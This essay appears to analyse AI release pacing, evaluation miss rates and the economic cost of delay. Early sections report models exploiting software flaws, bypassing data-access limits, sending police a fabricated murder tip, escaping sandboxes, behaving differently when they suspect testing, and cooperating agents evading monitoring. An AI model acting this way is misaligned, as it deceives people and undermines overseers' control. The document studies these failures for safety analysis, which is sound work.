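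Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around limits on its data access. On 18 July, during one test, it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police website's filters marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

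### A catch, and some better models

Testing also keeps some models from being released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks that users had authorised. Outsiders can't tell how much harm the decision prevented. Companies seldom announce the models they hold back, so testing probably stops more models than the public knows about.

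Anthropic's newer models have done much better than Mythos 5 on tests that resemble these incidents. Help Net Security reported the figures in the bottom row in November 2026.

| Behaviour in the test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% | – |
| Took a severely harmful action in a replica hacking exercise (Anthropic) | About 80% | About 30% | About 30% | – |
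| Went out of bounds in a deliberately weakened sandbox (Anthropic) | 39% | – | – | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 came out five months after Mythos 5, so these figures give some support to the view that developers fix problems fastest by building the next model. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

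The results of the two tests of Mythos 5.1 also differ by a factor of about 100. In Anthropic's replica, a model could succeed only by breaking the rules, which may explain much of the gap. A developer that had run only AISI's scenarios would have thought the problem was almost solved.

In the same AISI scenarios, OpenAI's newer models tried to deliver malicious code more often. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32 percent. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real exercise. But GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was practical difficulty rather than harm, so a more capable model with the same attitude would attack more often.

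### Whether haste was to blame

Nobody has shown that a shorter testing period caused any of these failures. OpenAI lacked a test for flattery, and Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but Gioino notes that Chan didn't name a specific incident.

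UK AISI comes closest to blaming the pace of development. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Capabilities grew faster than the evaluators updated their procedures, and a longer wait before each release wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

Haste contributed to one documented miss, in an investigation rather than a release. Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly in July, so it relied on an AI-assisted search, which overlooked the January break-in. In its hurry, it also accepted the models' claims that they had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

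To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare the miss rates of hurried and unhurried releases that were otherwise alike. To estimate miss rates, the research group EleutherAI suggests that developers keep old models and retest them with each new generation of audits. Once new audits stopped finding further faults in an old model, researchers could estimate what share of its faults the original audits had missed. EleutherAI found in Anthropic's published results that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same model, but nobody has yet connected such results to how much time testers had.

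#### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best-measured comparison comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept the priority deadline at 6 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) used approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004 to examine the deadlines' effects.

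Drug approvals began to cluster in the last weeks before a deadline. The researchers compared drugs approved in the final two months with those approved at other times, and looked at what happened once patients were taking them.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| Given a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
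| At least one dosage form discontinued by the maker | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 2 percent of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, a ratio of 5.5 would mean about 10 percent for drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval would run from 2.6 to 36 percent, so the study gives better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

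Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the data and prepared a rebuttal soon after the study appeared. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study assigned drugs to deadlines at random. Reviewers may have left the hardest cases until last, and those drugs might have caused more problems regardless of when the FDA approved them.

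Drug review also differs from AI testing in other ways. A drug company finishes its main trials before the review starts, so a deadline gives reviewers less time to judge the evidence but doesn't reduce the amount of evidence. AI testers often gather and judge evidence in the same few days, so a deadline could do more damage. Drugs also don't behave better during a trial, as an AI system might during a test. And the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while outside AI evaluators usually can't block a release.

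The study is about deadlines, not average speed, so a quick review with a flexible end date might have caused no extra problems. For AI, this gives more support to Bostrom's suggestion that test results should determine the launch date than to a fixed delay for every model.

### When harm is proportional

How much a higher miss rate matters depends on what undetected systems do. Suppose that n of them are in use, that each commits r harmful acts a month, that each act does h worth of damage, and that T months pass before somebody notices and stops it. The expected harm is

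n × r × h × T.

If r, h and T don't depend on the number of undetected systems, doubling that number doubles the harm. This assumption is reasonable for independent faults that developers can reverse, such as flattery in one company's model and password guessing in another's. In the earlier example, a rush that raised the number of undetected systems from 0.4 to 1.6 a year would then quadruple the harm.

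In such cases, finding faults sooner reduces harm as much as releasing fewer of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update after three days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If r and h were the same, a system that misbehaved for seven months would do about 70 times as much harm as one that misbehaved for three days. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a testing environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This cuts T almost to zero for the behaviour the classifier recognises, without delaying any release.

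T may also depend on n. When several systems share a fault, finding it in one makes it easier to find in the rest, as happened with the sandbox exploit that Mythos 5.1 shared with Fable 5. Harm then grows more slowly than the number of undetected systems. But if incidents arrive faster than investigators can deal with them, each one lasts longer, and harm grows faster than that number.

### Copies that fail together

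If 1,000 copies of one model each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of one fails each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten happen on the same day is about one in 100 million. If a single event triggers the fault in every copy, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on other days.

The average is one failure a day either way. For minor, reversible failures, the average may be all that matters. But suppose that a company's security staff can contain ten failures a day and that any more would cause a disaster. Independent failures would essentially never overwhelm them, but failures with the shared trigger would do so about once every three years.

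A record of small independent failures is therefore little evidence of how dangerous shared ones are. For the first few years, the copies with the shared trigger might well look safer, because they would have no failures.

### Agents that pool what they find

Copies can also help one another. During the UK exercise, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. UK AISI found that agents in later runs discovered and used them, even though it was testing each agent separately. At OpenAI, the message board let hundreds of agents help one another at once.

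Suppose an attack requires five separate discoveries and each agent has a 5 percent chance of making each one. An isolated agent has to make all five itself, while agents that share what they learn need only one member of the group to make each discovery.

| Number of agents | Chance that an attack succeeds if agents are isolated | Chance if they share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003% | 1% |
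| 20 | 0.0006% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.0016% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 97% |

The danger from isolated agents grows in proportion to their number and remains tiny. For agents that share, going from 10 to 50 agents raises the danger from 1 percent to 67 percent, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the threshold would appear with many other numbers.

These agents could all be copies of one model. A company that let one misaligned model through could face the outcome in the bottom row of the table, while ten companies that each let one through might face much less danger if their systems couldn't communicate. When agents cooperate, isolating them may do more good than modestly reducing the miss rate. But OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, so isolation needs testing too.

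### A failure nobody can undo

If one undetected system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the total damage matters less than the chance that it happens at all. Let c be the chance that a given undetected system causes such a catastrophe. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one of n does so is

1 − (1 − c)^n.

When c is 1 percent, cutting the number of undetected systems from ten to five lowers the total risk from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent, so slower releases and better tests are both well worth having. When c is 50 percent, the same cut lowers the risk only from 99.9 percent to 96.9 percent, and only preventing nearly every miss would make people safe.

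This helps explain why pessimists such as MIRI want a halt, while others are content with pacing. The two groups may agree about how much extra testing would lower the miss rate. But someone who thinks a single misaligned superintelligence would probably be fatal will see little benefit in reducing the number from four to two.

Shared faults can reduce this particular risk. If ten systems have exactly the same fault and would fail in the same circumstances, they are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, so the risk in the first example would be 1 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

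None of the incidents so far was irreversible on this scale, so we can't estimate c from them. But they show that a model can continue an attack despite having enough information to stop. This is a reason to think c will rise as models become more capable, unless developers fix the underlying fault.

### When AI builds the next AI

Harm could also build up without any single disaster. EleutherAI has published a mathematical model of AI development in which AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. The model divides the AI's share into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself.

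Cooperative AI sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI try to detect uncooperative work and fix its causes, but uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection, and misbehaviour gets harder to see as systems grow more complex.

A stripped-down version shows why the outcome isn't proportional to the number of misses. Let q be the uncooperative share of the work, k the leakage rate, and f the fraction of uncooperative work that gets detected and fixed. If both kinds of AI reproduce equally well, the uncooperative share in the next generation is (1 − f) × (k(1 − q) + q). It stops changing when

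q = (1 − f)k / (f + k − fk).

With leakage of 5 percent, the long-run shares are as follows.

| Fraction detected and fixed | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| None | 100% |

Lowering the fraction fixed from 50 percent to 30 percent adds about five percentage points to the uncooperative share, but lowering it from 10 percent to zero adds 69 points. If nothing is fixed, uncooperative work eventually dominates even when cooperative work turns uncooperative only slowly, because the model has no other way to turn it back.

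The full model lets the fraction fixed change over time and includes human labour. In EleutherAI's central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. It crosses 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10 percent as the start of high risk. The share would stay below that level if there were about three times as much monitoring, if known problems were fixed six times faster, or if leakage were half the estimated rate. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain assumptions, 35 percent of the simulated futures ended well.

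These figures rest on the assumption that all the misbehaviour companies now observe reproduces itself in later models. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is crude, and it isn't true today. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour did so, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 percent. The model also covers little of what happens once uncooperative AI is common. The AI might then attack its overseers as well as hide from them, or people might shift much more effort to safety.

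In this model, the share of misaligned systems moves towards the same long-run level, however many get past testing at the start. That level depends on how fast new faults appear and how well people correct them. A single bad year of testing would therefore do little lasting damage, but a permanent fall in the quality of monitoring could do a great deal.

Speed has no effect on the long-run level either, because EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar. Faster development follows the same path in fewer months. But the model assumes that nobody changes policy along the way, and changing policy takes calendar time. If AI labour grew twice as fast, the 1.4 years before the central path reaches high risk would shrink to about eight months, and a government that needed a year to respond would be too late.

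## How large the economic gains are, and what delay costs

AI already benefits the people who use it, and it may eventually raise economic output a great deal. Developing it more slowly would postpone some of those gains. The economic cost of slowing down therefore depends more on how much of AI's value is postponed, and for how long, than on its total value.

### What AI is worth so far

Most consumers pay nothing for AI, so company revenues miss much of its value to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues measured this value in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one offer between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

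| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion a year, equivalent to about half of one percent of American output, according to an update in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* By comparison, consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, not counting business customers. Collis had earlier estimated that in 2024 users gained $97 billion while the companies' American revenue was about $7 billion, giving users roughly 93 percent of the benefit.

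A minority of respondents accounts for much of the surplus. In March 2026, 12 percent turned down even $500. If each is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. Some may value AI at far more than $500 a month, in which case the total is too low, but others may simply find it easy to refuse money in a survey.

AI's contribution to the national output figures mostly reflects company spending on it rather than the benefits of using it. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision from a first estimate of 3.4 percent partly to the AI buildout. Investment in computers and related equipment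 rose at a 37.4 percent rate, according to the first estimate, as reported in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it. But much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. For that reason, the economist James Hamilton calls AI investment's net contribution to growth "more modest" in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

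Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to whether AI is useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out. The current rate is also barely above the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

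Brynjolfsson and his co-authors expect the gains to be hard to see at first, because businesses usually have to reorganise before a new general-purpose technology makes them more productive. Productivity statistics therefore lag behind adoption. This is plausible, but it means that nobody can yet tell from the statistics whether the effect is small or just slow to start.

### Why growth forecasts differ so much

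*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions that range from almost no effect to the fastest growth in history. One of the lowest came from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. A 2025 projection from the Wharton Budget Model puts the gain in output at 1.5 percent by 2035. The OECD estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade in the countries most exposed to it. At the other extreme, in 2024 the economist Anton Korinek described an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year.

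The share of work that AI can take over explains much of this range. Suppose that AI does a share a of all work at negligible cost, and that everyone who used to do it moves to the remaining work. If the economy needs the same mix of tasks as before, output per worker is multiplied by

1 / (1 − a).

| Share of work AI takes over | Rise in output per worker | Extra growth per year if this takes ten years |
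|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 25% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 100% | 7 points |
| 90% | 900% | 26 points |

If 90 percent of the work is automated, the remaining tenth, which economists call a bottleneck, limits output to ten times its old level. If nurses still have to do most of a hospital's work by hand, cheaper paperwork has a limited effect. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thought most of the tasks then exposed to AI were of little value, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably.

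Better models have made forecasts from 2024 partly out of date. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, for instance, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year from a list of tasks that GPT-4 could perform with supporting software. But better models don't remove bottlenecks unrelated to their ability, such as a shortage of power stations or a law that requires a human signature.

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will do research. If it only takes over existing tasks, growth speeds up temporarily, then returns to its old rate. If it also produces new ideas, including ideas for better AI, each advance can speed up the next. In a 2023 review, Trammell and Korinek described models in which this feedback makes growth keep accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a roughly even chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, but acknowledged that regulation, physical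 limits or misalignment might prevent it.

Most economists expect much less dramatic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey by Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth, compared with about 2 percent in standard medium-term forecasts. For a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can do years of research in months or days, the economists still predicted growth of only 3.5 percent.

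This is a surprisingly small response to such capable AI, and economists and believers in explosive growth disagree mainly about this point. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement comes mainly from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. The survey closed in February, before most of this year's acceleration. That acceleration may have made the rapid scenario more likely, but it doesn't show how the scenario would affect growth.

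### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and by 3 percent with it. If the faster growth starts a year late, output in every later year is lower by

1 − 1.02 / 1.03 = 0.97 percent.

American output ran at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official series reproduced in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. A loss of 0.97 percent would therefore be about $320 billion a year at present and would grow with the economy. A delay of two months would cost about a sixth as much, or $53 billion a year.

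The same calculation for other forecasts, treating each one as the growth of total output, gives a very wide range:

| Growth with AI | Basis for the figure | Output lost per year after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Acemoglu's estimate | $23 billion |
| 2.5% | Median forecast in the survey | $160 billion |
| 3% | The example above | $320 billion |
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for rapid AI progress | $480 billion |
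| 18% | Korinek's economy with AGI | $4.5 trillion |

These losses are permanent only if AI raises the growth rate for good. If AI instead raises growth by a percentage point a year for ten years and then has no more tasks to take over, a country that starts a year late gets the same ten years of extra growth and catches up completely by the eleventh year. Its total loss would be about $3.8 trillion, spread over the decade.

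Having AI is worth much more than having it a year sooner. In the example with 3 percent growth, AI adds about $21 trillion to American output over the first ten years. A one-year delay loses 18 percent of that gain, but only about 6 percent of the gain over 30 years. Someone who cites the whole value of AI to argue against a short delay overstates the cost of the delay several times over, and the error grows the longer the benefits last.

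### Existing models can spread while the frontier slows

The example also assumes that a delay stops all the extra growth for a year. Under pacing, though, banks, hospitals and schools could keep adopting existing models, and adoption is far from complete. About 56 percent of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, and the typical user in the March 2026 survey said AI supported only about a tenth of their work. Powerful technologies have often taken decades to change the economy as a whole.

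Suppose the spread of existing models accounts for 0.7 points of the extra point of growth, and better models account for the other 0.3. Halting improvement for a year would then cost just under $100 billion a year instead of $320 billion. If businesses typically need three years to adopt a new model, most of that loss wouldn't begin until three years later. Nobody has measured the real split, but under any plausible one, slowing frontier development would cost less than postponing AI altogether.

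Surveys of users give a little evidence about how much they gain from better models. From July 2025 to March 2026, consumer surplus rose by $56 billion a year. More than half of that increase came from existing users valuing AI more, perhaps partly because models had improved. From March to July 2026, however, the average value per user fell slightly, and the whole increase in surplus came from new users. Anthropic released Fable 5, a much stronger model, in June, with no visible effect on the average. July may have been too soon to see an effect, and three-quarters of users don't pay for AI, so many of them may never have tried the model. Businesses that give AI long and difficult jobs probably benefit more from frontier models than ordinary chatbot users do.

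Slowing the development of frontier models can also slow adoption. A company may be unable to use a model that makes a serious mistake in one case out of 20, but adopt its successor at once if the error rate falls to one in 1,000. In such jobs, delaying better models delays any use of AI. In jobs where current models are already usable, customers would put up with today's errors for longer. But companies use many of the same chips to train models and serve customers, so a pause in training could make existing models cheaper and faster to use.

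Output figures are a poor measure of the loss from delay in medicine and science. Suppose a stronger model would design a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If pacing delays the model by a year and every later step takes as long as before, about 10,000 more people die, though national output might hardly change. Bostrom's argument about the victims of delay extends this reasoning to nearly all deaths. But if the drug would have waited a year for a place in clinical trials anyway, delaying the model causes no extra deaths. Delay therefore does the most harm in fields that are short of ideas rather than laboratories, patients or permission to proceed.

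### Who pays for speed

Some costs of rapid development reduce the net gain, while others only change who receives it. Karger and colleagues' respondents expect the rapid scenario to eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. Their output forecasts already allow for people leaving work, so subtracting those workers' lost production would count it twice. But output doesn't include the hardship of losing a job. If a faster pace displaced an extra 500,000 people every year and each suffered a loss worth $50,000, the cost would be $25 billion a year. That is about 8% of a $320 billion gain, but more than the entire $23 billion gain implied by Acemoglu's estimate.

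Evidence of such displacement is mixed so far. One American study that Karger and colleagues review found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may be responsible.

The gains may also go mainly to people who own companies. Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the past year, much less than productivity. AI may not be the cause, and a lower share for workers doesn't reduce the total gain. But an extra $1,000 does more good for a cleaner than for a millionaire, so a gain that goes mostly to shareholders is worth less than its dollar value suggests.

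Higher electricity bills are partly a transfer of the same kind. When data centres push up the price of power, some of what households lose becomes income for power companies. Only the rest, such as the cost of running more expensive power stations, reduces the gain to society.

Data centre construction may also be reducing investment in housing, which fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter. Rainey writes that data centres "squeezed out" home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates instead, and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both could be right if borrowing for data centres helps keep interest rates high, but neither report shows how many homes went unbuilt because of AI.

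### What investors stand to lose

Delay has a more immediate cost for the companies building AI. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. Even a 10 percent annual return on $7 trillion would require $700 billion in profit a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills reports that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations.

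Chips lose value whether or not anyone has a good model to run on them. If a company expects a data centre to earn money for five years and has to wait a year for a model to run in it, it may lose a fifth of the earnings while still paying its lenders. A delay announced before the company orders the chips costs it much less. The more companies commit in advance, the harder they will find it to slow down, even if the case for slowing down gets stronger.

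A company's loss from waiting can be larger than society's, though. If one developer waits and its customers switch to a rival, the developer loses the sales, but the customers lose only the difference in quality between the two models. That difference may be small, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If a company uses its chips for existing models while it waits, the public still gets some benefit from those chips.

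A sudden halt would do wider damage. Business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate in the third quarter, and AI accounted for much of the increase, so builders and equipment makers would lose work before other industries could hire them. A gradual slowdown would give them more time to adjust, and other kinds of investment could recover as competition for workers and credit eased.

The profits developers lose from a delay can also understate its cost to society. In a 2004 study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators captured about 3 percent of the total benefit of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. If AI follows the same pattern, a delay that costs developers $3 billion in profits from new products could cost everyone else $97 billion.

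## How much risk the gains could justify

Economists can compare lost growth with human extinction by expressing income and survival as amounts of well-being, based on how much money people accept in return for small risks to their lives. The acceptable risk then depends less on how rich AI could make people than on how quickly extra wealth stops improving their lives and whether AI also lengthens them.

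### When to switch AI off

The economist Chad Jones proposed the simplest such model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published the following year. A society can switch on an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Afterwards the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so a planner chooses T to maximise

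e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The first term is the chance of survival. The second is u, the well-being people get from their new level of consumption. Today's consumption is set to 1, and death counts as zero well-being.

One more year of AI costs an expected δ × u(c), where c is consumption. It also raises consumption by g × c, which adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being if u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

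u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the right side is 10, so the society should run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

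How long that takes depends on the shape of u. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than it does under logarithmic utility, where γ is 1. They represent this with a higher γ. If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and involves a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones reports the same figures in both cases.

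If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on for either value of γ. With 10 percent growth, the highest yearly risk at which the planner should ever switch it on is one-sixth of the growth rate, or 1.7 percent. Jones chose such rapid growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and calls his two risk figures "completely made up". If AI added only 1.5 percentage points to growth, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected in their rapid scenario, the limit would be 0.25 percent a year. If it added half a point, their median forecast, the limit would be about 0.08 percent.

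Logarithmic utility also has the strange consequence that making the AI safer raises the total risk, because the planner then runs it for so much longer. At an extinction risk of 0.5 percent a year, the best running time is 140 years, with a 50 percent chance of extinction over that period. Few people would want a government to use an improvement in safety that way, which is a good reason to give more weight to the results for higher γ.

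The model also predicts that rich and poor people will disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. At a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, this person would want to run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would refuse to start it. Both would face the same risk, whoever made the decision.

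### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

When γ is 2, well-being cannot exceed 7, however rich people become, and the average American is already at 6. Infinite wealth would therefore improve each year of life by only a sixth. Doubling lifespans could add far more.

Jones shows this with a second model, in which a society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the entire risk of extinction comes at the time of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

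| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, total well-being comes to 325 units without AI and 342 with 10 percent growth, so the limit is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. Halving the death rate raises the total with AI to 458 and the limit to 29 percent. Longer lives also explain Bostrom's far higher limit of 97 percent, since he assumes that success would add many centuries to each life.

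The ceiling on well-being may not be fixed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with nearly the same title as Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, notes an objection from Philip Trammell: an infinitely rich person today can buy medicines and electronics that no fortune could have bought 1,000 years ago. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, the ceiling will rise, and the risk limits for γ of 2 or 3 are too low.

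Discounting means giving less weight to well-being the later it comes. Less discounting can either lower or raise the limit on the extinction risk that AI's gains could justify. When Jones gives the future more weight, the limit for infinite wealth with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction counts as a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent.

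The 91 percent limit depends on how Jones treats population growth. He holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and his planner counts the well-being of all the extra people. If births fell enough to leave population growth unchanged, longer lives would add nothing to the planner's total and the limit would return to 3.1 percent. That also seems wrong, because it gives no weight to anyone's wish to go on living. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people, and he acknowledges that many would want lower limits for that reason.

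### What to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, Jones assumes AI will be developed and asks what a society should pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

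In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. At present that would cost the United States about $5 trillion a year.

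Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 percent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions and gave no weight to future generations, and the average was 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

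Spending nothing is best when the danger is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main example, spending nothing would be best if the money were five times less effective. Jones assumes how effective the spending is rather than measuring it, so his paper gives better evidence that reducing the risk is valuable than that spending can reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

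The same value of life can be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce risk to justify its cost. In the earlier example of a temporary boost to growth, a one-year delay cost the United States a total of about $3.8 trillion, or about $11,000 per person. The delay would be worth that cost if it lowered each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.11 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.89 percent. But if the delay also postponed cures for most causes of death, as Bostrom fears, it would have to lower the risk by roughly one or two percentage points.

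### Waiting for a safer system

Jones's model of when to stop assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. The forum post adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the danger over time. With γ just above 1, these changes shorten the best running time for AI from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another.

The planner's patience explains the difference. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate r, the planner should now stop when the value of a year of life reaches

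(g − 0.02) / δ − 0.02 / r.

With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, a discount rate of 4 percent gives 7.5, which takes 15 years to reach. A discount rate of 1 percent gives 6, so the planner never starts. Patient people have more to lose, because ordinary growth would eventually make their descendants rich anyway.

The post also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, after which AI brings 30 percent growth. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

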